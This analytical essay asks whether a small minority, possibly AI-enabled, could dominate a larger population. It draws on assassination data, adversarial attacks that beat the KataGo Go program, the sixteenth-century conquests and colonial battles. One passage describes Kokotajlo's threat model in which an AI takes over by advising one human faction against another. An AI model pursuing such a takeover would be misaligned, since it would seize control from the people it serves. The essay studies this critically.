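Every ruler has had the weakness Hobbes observed, that the weakest can kill the strongest, and people have tried to exploit it many times. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, searched the archives of three American newspapers for attempts on the lives of national leaders from 1875 to 2004. They excluded coups and plots discovered before anyone acted. Of the 298 attempts they found, 251 were serious, meaning that somebody used a weapon. Fifty-nine killed the leader, or 20 per cent of all the attempts and 24 per cent of the serious ones. The share for all plots must be lower, since many never led to an attempt.

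Even so, 24 per cent is far higher than one in a million. Four independent attempts at those odds would kill a leader about two times in three. Most leaders survived because few people tried to kill them; the chance of an attempt in a given country and year was about 2.4 per cent. A leader's yearly risk of death by assassination fell from nearly 1 per cent in the 1910s to below 0.3 per cent by the end of the period.

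Jones and Olken also found that larger countries see more attempts, as the argument from numbers would predict, but the effect is modest. By their estimate, a leader of 300 million people faces about 75 per cent more risk each year than a leader of 7.5 million, even though the larger country has forty times as many people who might try. Its leader may have better guards, which could explain part of the gap, but attempts clearly do not rise in proportion to population.

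To measure what a killing changes, they compared successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck largely decides which succeed. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before the explosion of a bomb that would probably have killed him, because bad weather had ruled out flying and he had a train to catch. Countries whose autocrat was killed were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies by the following year than countries where the attempt failed. Over the next twenty years, the share of leadership changes that followed the rules was 19 percentage points higher. The difference in democracy was still visible after ten years but had largely disappeared after twenty. In democracies, killing the leader made no clear difference to institutions.

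Killing an autocrat sometimes changes the regime, but it usually doesn't bring democracy. A failed attempt may make things slightly worse, although the estimates for failures are less reliable. Weighing both outcomes by how often they occur, Jones and Olken estimate that an attempt on an autocrat raises the chance of democratisation by about 3 percentage points. The average attempt also killed 2.4 bystanders and wounded 6.7.

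If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of ending a regime, a hundred attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of ending it. But there were only 298 known attempts worldwide in 130 years, spread over the leaders of 187 countries. Democratisation is also an imperfect measure of a ruling minority's fall, since one autocratic group can replace another.

The short-run effect was larger, at about 20 points, when the autocrat had ruled for more than ten years, possibly because such regimes had come to depend on one person. A minority that shared command among several people would be less exposed to this weakness, but it would have to keep them from turning on one another.

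## Experiments on defeating a superior system through one weakness

People who face a much stronger system may not know whether it has a fatal weakness, whereas an assassin knows in advance that a bullet can kill a ruler. Researchers have studied this situation in the board game Go, where the best programs are stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

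In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. More search makes it stronger. The researchers estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human once it examines more than about 128 positions per move.

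### How the attack on KataGo works

The researchers trained a small neural network in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, so that it learned to beat that one opponent rather than to play Go better in general. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to help predict KataGo's next move, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

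The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and got a second attacker that wins in a different way. This attacker builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

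This second attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers also had KataGo examine a billion continuations in each of five positions from which it had gone on to lose, and it chose a losing move every time.

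Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or roughly a year's work for six data-centre graphics chips of a 2017 model. That was 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and an earlier version trained with about half as much won 94 per cent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Yet the attacker is bad at Go, and ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server.

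### Finding the flaw and using it

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either flaw in three years of ordinary play before a deliberate machine search found both. This counts against the idea that a large population will find a weakness by chance simply because it is large.

Using the flaw was much easier than finding it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and carried out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against an unaffiliated program, the strongest then playing on a public Go server, and also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against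 several more programs.

For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's strongest professionals, played KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone head start and won two games to one, apparently without using any such trick. An expert who knew the flaw could win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

So if one group found a method and taught it to others before the minority repaired the flaw, the majority would not need millions of skilled attackers.

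### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. The researchers then trained the attacker against the newer networks for about 1,150 more GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

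In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training the program to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker against the updated program. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's original network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and the program's developer suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings.

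After completing each defence, they trained new attackers against it. The table shows how often the new attackers won, by the number of positions the defended program examined per move.

| Defended program | New attacker | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Refined ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
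| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | – | – | 78% |

The vision transformer played at about the level of top professionals, and the other programs were clearly stronger. Training an attacker against any of the KataGo versions took between 5 and 26 per cent of the computing used to train that version. Training the attacker against the vision transformer took more computing than training the program itself, because the researchers had trained the program only briefly.

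Only the "gift" attack was a new kind of exploit, and all the others were variants of the ring attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. This attack works poorly when KataGo searches much further ahead. KataGo's developer agreed about two of the others, classing both the separately trained attack and the one on the vision transformer as ring attacks. He was commenting on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work. FAR.AI is a non-profit that employed several of the researchers.

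To a human, these variants are a single trick with a simple answer, capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. Tseng and colleagues think that anyone who knew how to beat one variant would almost certainly know how to beat them all. KataGo did not generalise this way. In the nine-round experiment, each new version beat nearly all the earlier attackers when it had a moderate amount of search, but the next variant usually beat it. A ruling minority could likewise fix every known instance of a weakness and remain vulnerable to new variants of it.

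The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions but almost none at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, training to find new attacks took about 5,100 GPU-days, while training to defend against known ones took about 280. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program might become fully secure if it trained against enough different attacks, and they suggest looking for ways to generate them with less computation.

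Board size mattered too. None of the ring or gift attacks won on boards smaller than 11 by 11, and KataGo's lead developer considers the 8 by 8 game tentatively solved, at least in its main lines of play. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition for defence, that investment is fully effective once the defender can cover every point. A full-sized board has too many positions to cover, and a country has many more.

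A different design has since reduced the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two types of network and cut a ring attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. The paper left other kinds of attack to future research, and in Tseng and colleagues' experiments newly trained attackers broke each defence. The newest KataGo network in those experiments dates from May 2024, and KataGo has since added support for transformers, so the exact win rates may no longer hold. But changing the architecture alone did not fix the flaw when the researchers tried it.

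### What rebels would lack

These experiments are good evidence that a system can be far better than its opponents on average and still have a decisive flaw. They are also a reason to be less confident that a regime has no such flaw just because nobody has found one. But the attackers had advantages that a population ruled by an armed minority would not have.

The researchers had a copy of KataGo, and the second attacker played about a million training games against it. The copy did not learn from those games, but a regime does learn from failed attempts. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving Go programs the same ability by updating them while an attacker is still trying to learn an exploit.

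Losing also did the attackers no harm. Pelrine needed more than 20 tries to reproduce one of the later attacks against KataGo when it searched 512 positions per move. In a series of uprisings, the people who learned from the first few failures might not survive to make a twentieth attempt.

The second attacker had trained only against KataGo, but the researchers also tested it against two other very strong programs, with no copy of either to practise on. It won 6 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Even at those rates, an attacker with unlimited games would soon win one, but rebels with a single attempt would probably fail.

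This disadvantage would shrink if the minority used systems that other people could get. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could learn an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one. If the minority built its security software or its drones on widely available AI, its opponents could therefore practise on that AI. Developing everything in secret would avoid this, but the minority would lose the help of outsiders who find and report flaws.

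The ring attack also made KataGo lose games without destroying it, and its developer then retrained it. For one defeat to end a minority's rule, the flaw would have to affect something the minority could not replace, or affect all its forces at once. A flaw common to all forces is more plausible for machines than for human soldiers, because thousands of drones may run the same software.

Human supervisors might help the minority. A player of ordinary skill could have avoided KataGo's losing moves if told when to step in. Knowing when is difficult, though, because the program's own estimate showed no sign of trouble until it was too late.

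### Who finds flaws first in software

*Beyond the Board* compares the nine rounds of attack and defence to the arms race in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, too, machines increasingly do the searching for weaknesses. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could carry out simulated multi-stage network attacks. It could also find and exploit software flaws without human guidance.

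Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It gave access to its own staff and a few customers, and later to the members of Project Glasswing, which include Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. The members were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic warned that the repairs might take years, while leading AI models would probably become substantially more capable within months.

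The same model can thus look for flaws in its owner's systems and in everyone else's. In the simple race described earlier, a minority whose AI searched nine times as fast as the majority would find nine in ten of the flaws in both sides' systems before the majority did.

Even that large advantage might not make the minority safe. If its systems had ten fatal flaws and the races to reach them were independent, the majority would still have a 65 per cent chance of winning at least one. An AI a hundred times as fast as the majority could cut that chance to below 10 per cent. The minority's safety therefore depends on both how many fatal flaws its systems have and how good its AI is.

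Defenders who search their own system for weaknesses can also miss ones that an outsider would find. In the nine-round Go experiment, the defenders spent eighteen times as much computing on generating attacks as on learning to resist them. A new attacker, trained without access to those rounds, still beat the final program most of the time when it searched 512 positions per move, though not when it searched further. The defenders had looked mainly at variations on attacks they already had.

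The majority's chance of finding such a weakness therefore depends heavily on its access to AI. KataGo's weakness was simple enough for a person to exploit, but a machine had to find it, and a population that had lost its computers might never have found it. Anthropic used its head start to let other organisations repair their systems, but a minority with the same head start could choose to repair only its own. Its advantage would last until someone else had a comparable model, so it would have a reason to act early or to stop others from building one.

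## Conquests by small forces in the sixteenth century

Between 1507 and 1572, Spanish expeditions that began with a few hundred men conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, and Portuguese forces of about a thousand captured some of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo (2020) argued from these cases, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a much larger society quickly. Popular versions of these conquests leave out details that affect how well they support his argument, especially who did the fighting.

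### Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and some cannon. The University of Idaho puts the population of the Aztec empire at about 5 million. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had about 200,000 people, as many as Paris at the time.

Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades, fought the Spaniards when they arrived that September and then joined them. According to *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021), Tlaxcala offered them tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the land and of local warfare, food, and a safe place to retreat.

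In November the Aztec emperor, Montezuma, lodged the Spaniards in a palace next to his own. In the traditional account, Cortés soon took him hostage and governed the city through him. The historian Matthew Restall doubts this in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). The Spaniards spent 235 days in the city before open war, and nothing they wrote there survives, although Cortés, a former notary, had good reason to keep records for a future trial. Restall infers that Montezuma was in control for most of that time and that the Spaniards seized him only when war was close. Álvaro Enrigue, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, accepts much of this but objects that Restall ignores several soldiers' testimony that Montezuma had accepted some kind of allegiance to the Spanish king. Some of that testimony was meant to incriminate Cortés.

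Holding the emperor did not give the Spaniards lasting control. In the spring of 1520 Cortés went back to the coast to fight Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor had sent with a larger force to arrest him. Cortés won and took the survivors into his own army. Meanwhile the men he had left in the capital massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Montezuma died during the uprising, killed by either the Spaniards or his own subjects. The Spaniards fled the city on 30 June, and Cortés lost two thirds of his men, according to Fitch (2004).

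The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. The Aztecs were trying to unite all the native states against them, but a Tlaxcalan ruler, Maxixcatzin, persuaded his people to keep their alliance with the Spanish.

Narváez's expedition had also brought smallpox, which reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) shows that it killed Montezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out and reigned for only eighty days. A new Aztec ruler normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them. Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do this, and Cortés won over or defeated the towns one by one. Smallpox also killed Maxixcatzin and other leaders allied with Cortés. By Cortés's own account, people then asked him to appoint new chiefs, which gave him a say in who governed.

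The final siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521. On the last day there were 980 Spaniards in the city, and Restall estimates that they made up one soldier in 200 on their side. Other estimates of their indigenous allies go as low as 80,000, which would make the Spaniards about one in 80. By Restall's count, the attackers outnumbered the defenders five to one. If 1,000 Spaniards had fought 80,000 Aztec warriors without allies, each would have had to be 6,400 times as effective as an opponent to match them under Lanchester's square law. The Spaniards contributed horses, steel, cannon and thirteen small warships that fought the Aztec canoes on the lake.

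Even the figure of 500 men is misleading, because ships kept bringing more. Between 2,600 and 3,000 Spaniards landed during the war, and about two thirds of them died.

Fitch writes that after the city fell, Spain took the rest of the century to conquer Mexico. Tlaxcala secured partial self-government and helped Spain conquer other peoples, from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Aztec nobles were still governing Mexico City in 1620, under a Spanish viceroy. By then epidemics and forced labour had reduced the indigenous population by about 90 per cent, and settlers and enslaved Africans had replaced many of the dead.

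### Pizarro in Peru, 1532–72

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic, probably smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years earlier. Two of the emperor's other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war, and Atahualpa had just won it when Pizarro reached him.

Pizarro said he came in peace and invited Atahualpa to a meeting in the town of Cajamarca. Atahualpa brought several thousand attendants, few of them armed. The Spaniards attacked from the buildings around the square with guns, horses and swords, killed many of the attendants and took Atahualpa alive. His army, camped nearby, did not try to rescue him. Inca officials kept obeying Atahualpa while he was a prisoner and collected a huge ransom in gold and silver.

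After killing Atahualpa in 1533, Pizarro occupied the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Incas who had opposed Atahualpa. He ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered also joined the Spaniards, and thousands of Cañari warriors fought beside them in what is now Ecuador.

Manco escaped in 1536 and besieged Cuzco, where fewer than 200 Spaniards held out with many indigenous auxiliaries. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. As his followers lost heart, he retreated to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains. The Incas had begun to adapt by then. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), reviewed in Dyck's *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), describes them capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

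Manco's successors held Vilcabamba until 1572, when a Spanish expedition captured the last of them, Túpac Amaru. The Spaniards kept control of most of the country even though, for part of those forty years, they were fighting one another in civil wars that killed Pizarro and several other leaders.

Much of this story rests on weak evidence. Covey points out that few people recorded the last days of Inca rule as they happened, and that most of the printed accounts came from Spaniards who had not taken part.

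### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1507–15

Afonso de Albuquerque had a more limited aim. In 1506 he and the king of Portugal planned to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean without conquering the empires behind them. Portugal was a small, fairly poor country, and its ships had first reached India only eight years earlier.

Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents knew about gunpowder and sometimes had more cannon than he did, but Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better. He also found allies in local disputes. In 1510 a privateer named Timoji encouraged him to attack Goa, on the west coast of India, and supplied men. Albuquerque took the city, lost it within months to the army of the sultan of Bijapur, and took it again in November. The next year he captured Malacca, a rich city-state on the strait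 between the Malay Peninsula and Sumatra. He won there without capturing the sultan, who escaped.

Albuquerque had not completed the plan by 1513, although Kokotajlo says he had. His attack on Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515.

The Portuguese, operating from their ports, made merchant ships buy passes and attacked ships without them. They ruled few people inland. The king of Hormuz kept his throne as a Portuguese vassal. Portugal lost Hormuz in 1622 and Malacca in 1641, but it held Goa until 1961.

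### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought nobody could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and spent much of their energy fighting their own side. Their technology was better than their opponents', but it was the kind of lead a society could gain before the industrial revolution.

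Kokotajlo doubts that technology was enough. He does not think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of this kind of conquest. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for a century. Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas apparently knew nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI could take over even if its skills exceeded its opponents' by no more than the conquerors' did. It might need no new weapons, and it could start by advising one human faction against another.

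Experience explains Pizarro's success better than it explains that of Cortés. According to Restall, Cortés had taken no part in earlier expeditions of conquest and was a man of ordinary abilities. He could have learned from other people's expeditions during his fifteen years in the Caribbean, but that is a much smaller advantage than a century of Portuguese practice. The 500 warriors in the thought experiment would also have had no ships bringing more soldiers, horses and arms, so their failure would not show that a lack of skill was the cause.

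Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian, that he is still unsure how the conquests happened, and that the cases prove nothing about AI. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories. One of them, William Prescott's work from the 1840s, is an awkward choice for settling the matter, because Dyck identifies Prescott as a main source of the story in which brave and technologically advanced Europeans do everything that matters.

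### Who conquered whom

Dyck considers it misleading even to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) made this objection famous. The Publishers Weekly review of the book describes the conquest as "in many respects a civil war between natives". In a 2021 afterword, Restall criticises his own phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances themselves.

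Kokotajlo acknowledges the allies' role. He says that the conquests succeeded largely through diplomacy, and he gives the size of the indigenous army at Tenochtitlan. Still, the objection means that his cases show a small force joining one part of a divided majority against another and ending up in control, rather than beating a majority in battle.

Tlaxcala and its neighbours had far more soldiers than the Spaniards at the moment of victory, so it is surprising that they didn't end up in charge. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to exploit the conquerors' quarrels as the conquerors had exploited local ones. He attributes this partly to skill, but mostly to other factors that he does not identify.

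Carballo offers a partial explanation. A dominant city in central Mexico usually took tribute from other cities and left their politics and religion alone, and the allies seem to have expected something similar after the war. Spain was building an empire that intervened much more directly, but at first it had too few people in Mexico to do so, and local nobles kept their positions. The balance of power shifted over decades as settlers arrived by ship and epidemics killed the people those nobles governed. Spain could also keep sending armies across the Atlantic, which the Tlaxcalans could not do.

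Alliances could also break down. In 1524 Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, invaded Guatemala with a force in which indigenous soldiers from Mexico far outnumbered Spaniards. The Kaqchikel Maya joined him against their rivals, then turned on him and rebelled twice, but by then the Spaniards had allies from Mexico to use against them. Local allies who change sides are in a weak position if the minority can recruit elsewhere.

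### How much disease explains

Critics of Kokotajlo's essay have argued that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas and that technology and cunning mattered little. One suggested that the real lesson is about engineered pandemics. Kokotajlo has three replies.

Kokotajlo points out that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. This is his best evidence that a small force can win without an epidemic, but it supports a smaller claim, because Albuquerque took ports, while Cortés and Pizarro helped to bring down empires. The disease explanation predicts that difference. Kokotajlo replies that Portugal's main advantages were at sea, which would also explain why its conquests stayed on the coast. The Portuguese case alone can't settle which explanation is right. Malacca still gives Kokotajlo's argument some support, since it was an independent state and Albuquerque drove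 out its ruler.

Kokotajlo's second point is about timing, and McCaa's dates support it for Mexico. Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital and taken Montezuma prisoner before smallpox reached central Mexico. The disease also killed on both sides. Kokotajlo's case is weaker for the period after June 1520, when the Aztecs had beaten the Spaniards but then lost their new ruler and many of their commanders to smallpox. The Spaniards met no opposition when they re-entered Texcoco, near the capital, in January 1521, partly because many warriors were still too weak to fight. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, a Spanish soldier, later testified that smallpox and measles had killed more than a quarter of the population and hastened the end of the war.

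Kokotajlo also argues that Cortés would have faced long odds even if 90 per cent of the population had died, because an Aztec empire of 500,000 would still have had a thousand people for each of his first 500 soldiers. One critic replied that losing nine tenths of its people would also destroy a society's chain of command, and so reduce its strength by much more than nine tenths. The critic's reasoning is sound, but the 90 per cent figure they both used is wrong for the war in Mexico, because the population took about eighty years to fall that far. The historian Francis Brooks had argued that the smallpox epidemic of 1520 was no worse than smallpox in Europe. McCaa reexamined Brooks's sources and many others, and concluded that the death rate was several times the European rate but below half.

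The critic's point about command still holds despite this correction, because an epidemic can damage leadership without killing nine people in ten. In Peru, the deaths of one emperor and his heir were enough to start a civil war. Kokotajlo suggested testing the disease explanation by looking at Europe after the Black Death, where he expected to find few cases of small groups of outsiders taking over kingdoms. That comparison would be informative only if outsiders with some immunity and unfamiliar weapons had been ready to try.

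The case for disease is much stronger as an explanation of lasting control. Kokotajlo himself thinks that depopulation may have helped the Spaniards to dominate their former allies, and that it later left native peoples unable to compete with settlers. The majority could not wait for the conquerors to weaken, because its own numbers were collapsing. In tropical Africa, diseases such as malaria killed Europeans, who did not conquer most of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

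### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipates the complaint that he picked his cases for their success. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed, and that the conquerors did not have many failures for every success. He chose Cortés and Pizarro first, predicted that the same period would include a similar conqueror, and then found Albuquerque.

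But many small forces failed. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Alvarado led an expedition to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534. Many of the indigenous people he had forced to come with him died in the snow of the Andes, and he found that another Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556 without establishing a lasting colony. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese from the coast near Canton in 1521 and 1522.

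None of this refutes Kokotajlo, who claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". One clear case is enough to prove that. Estimating how likely the next attempt is to succeed requires counting the failures as well as the famous victories. Even the victories could have gone the other way. Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* quotes the military historian Ross Hassig's remark that the conquest of Mexico had many plausible turning points.

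The Spanish failure against the Mapuche of southern Chile is the most informative, because the Spaniards had the same horses, steel and diseases there as in Peru. Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and then pushed south into Mapuche territory. The Mapuche had no emperor and lived in independent kin groups that chose war leaders when they needed them. One of these leaders, Lautaro, had worked as Valdivia's groom while a captive, so he knew how the Spaniards handled horses. In December 1553 his army killed Valdivia and all the Spaniards with him at Tucapel. According to the chronicles, Lautaro sent in one group after another, so that fresh warriors faced tired men and horses. Under Lanchester's equations this tactic would waste an advantage in numbers, because the equations leave out exhaustion.

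The Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557, but the war continued. The Mapuche used long pikes against cavalry, chose broken or marshy ground, and in time bred horses and became formidable riders. Within two generations, this diffusion had removed one of the Spaniards' main advantages. In 1598 a Mapuche force surprised and killed the governor of Chile, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured Túpac Amaru twenty-six years earlier. By 1604 the Spaniards had lost their towns on the mainland south of the Biobío river. In 1641 they accepted the river as a frontier, and most Mapuche land stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied it in the second half of the nineteenth century. Chile had much less silver than Peru, so Spain had less reason to persist, but Spain still paid for a standing army there through most of the seventeenth century.

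In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman argues more broadly against the theory that superior weapons and military organisation gave Europeans dominance over the rest of the world from about 1500. The forces they sent overseas were small, often private, and unlike the large armies that fought in Europe. They depended on local allies, and in Asia they usually had to defer to the major empires. They could hold ports because rulers whose wealth came from land cared less about the sea. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon.

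Albuquerque's opponents never used most of their strength against him. The sultan of Bijapur wanted Goa back, but he had rivals on land who threatened him more. A small force can survive for a long time if it takes only what its strongest neighbours can do without, but this would not help a group that tried to rule everyone.

### The mechanism in each case

Allies were decisive in Mexico, and a military history that McCaa quotes calls the victory "more political than military". Without Tlaxcala, the Spaniards who fled the capital in 1520 would probably have died within weeks, and about a thousand men could not have besieged a city of 200,000. Spanish weapons made the Spaniards valuable partners, and smallpox weakened the defence at a critical time. Capturing Montezuma achieved much less, because the Aztecs replaced him and fought on.

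In Peru, the capture of the ruler came closest to deciding the outcome. The Inca state was highly centralised, the succession was already disputed, and officials kept obeying the captive ruler. Horses and steel made the ambush possible and helped a small garrison survive at Cuzco, but 168 men could not have fought their way through the whole empire. Disease had caused the succession crisis before the Spanish arrived, and allies helped them complete the conquest after the capture.

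Weapons mattered most in the Indian Ocean, where better ships let Albuquerque's force of about a thousand men choose where to fight and leave if they lost. He still needed local partners, and his aims were modest.

In these cases, a small group did not need overwhelming weapons if it could recruit enough collaborators, and a divided population supplied them. If an AI-enabled minority could do without human collaborators, Cortés and Pizarro would be poor precedents for it. Peru, unlike the Mapuche, also had a single ruler whose capture could paralyse the state. A population with many independent leaders is harder to take over all at once, although it may find it harder to act together. The Mapuche had decades to learn, on land they knew, from an enemy whose horses they could capture and breed, while the Incas had four years between Cajamarca and Manco's rebellion.

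## Industrial weapons against larger armies in the nineteenth century

The Mapuche could breed the horses they captured from the Spaniards, but by the late nineteenth century the most important weapons in colonial wars came from factories. People without factories had to buy these weapons, capture them or fight without them. The main one was the breech-loading rifle, which loads at the rear of the barrel and fires several times faster than a musket. Three African battles show most of the range of results. The figures for African losses are estimates.

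| Battle | Colonial force | Opposing army | Colonial dead | Opposing dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 with modern rifles, machine guns, 52 field guns and gunboats | 35,000–50,000 with spears and older rifles | 48 | about 12,000 |
| Isandlwana, 1879 | about 1,800 with breech-loading rifles, two field guns and rockets | 20,000–25,000 with spears and some old guns | over 1,300 | 1,000–3,000 |
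| Adwa, 1896 | 14,500–17,800 with breech-loading rifles and 56 field guns | 73,000 to over 100,000, mostly with breech-loading rifles, and about 42 field guns | about 6,000 | 4,000–7,000 |

### Omdurman, 1898

The Mahdists had taken Khartoum from a British general in 1885, and Britain later sent General Herbert Kitchener up the Nile to destroy their state. On 2 September 1898 Kitchener's army stood in an arc, with the river and his gunboats behind it and a wide plain in front. Soon after six in the morning the Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, sent about 16,000 men across the plain.

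The field guns opened fire at about 2,750 metres, and the machine guns and rifles joined in as the attackers came within their range. About 4,000 attackers fell dead or wounded, and none got closer than 50 metres. Some of the attackers had rifles but did little damage with them.

The range of the guns decided the battle, and the Khalifa's plan increased its effect. Some of his commanders had urged a night attack, which might have brought their men close before the gunners could see them. He instead attacked in daylight over open ground, which made his army the kind of exposed force that Biddle describes.

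The Khalifa had a better chance later that morning, when Kitchener left his position and marched on the city. A brigade of about 3,000 mainly Sudanese soldiers under Hector MacDonald was guarding the rear when some 15,000 men attacked it from behind a hill. The Khalifa had ordered another large force to attack from the north at the same time, but it arrived after the first attack had failed. MacDonald could therefore turn his battalions to face each attack separately, and the Khalifa's numbers counted for less, as Lanchester's laws would suggest. Even so, most of Kitchener's casualties came from this brigade.

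At Omdurman, Kitchener had at least half as many men as the Khalifa, and two thirds of Kitchener's men were Egyptian or Sudanese, so the battle is not really an example of a few soldiers beating a multitude. But about 250 Mahdists were killed for each of Kitchener's soldiers killed, so a much smaller force might have won if it had had enough ammunition and had not been attacked from behind.

### Isandlwana, 1879

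In January 1879 Lord Chelmsford invaded the Zulu kingdom in south-eastern Africa. Bartle Frere, Britain's High Commissioner there, had provoked the war without his government's approval. Chelmsford camped with his main column below a hill called Isandlwana. He did not dig trenches or draw his wagons into a circle, which he said would take a week. At dawn on 22 January he took about 2,800 men away to look for the Zulu army.

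The Zulu commanders had much better information than Chelmsford. Their army had marched 80 kilometres in five days behind a screen of scouts, while Chelmsford had covered 16 in ten. The Zulu army was now hiding in a valley a few miles from the British camp. Some historians think the Zulu deliberately drew Chelmsford in the wrong direction. At about eleven o'clock British scouts looked into the valley and saw some 20,000 warriors sitting in silence. The warriors attacked at once.

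The British infantry had Martini-Henry rifles, which a trained soldier could fire ten to twelve times a minute. More than half of the force were African and colonial troops, and only about one in ten of the African infantry had a gun. British fire stopped the Zulu centre for about an hour. But the Zulu always attacked with two fast wings that went around the enemy while the centre held its attention. The troops at the right end of the British line, who had been fighting longest, fell back when their fire slackened, which exposed the men next to them. The Zulu reached the British before they could close up, and at close range spears were as good as rifles.

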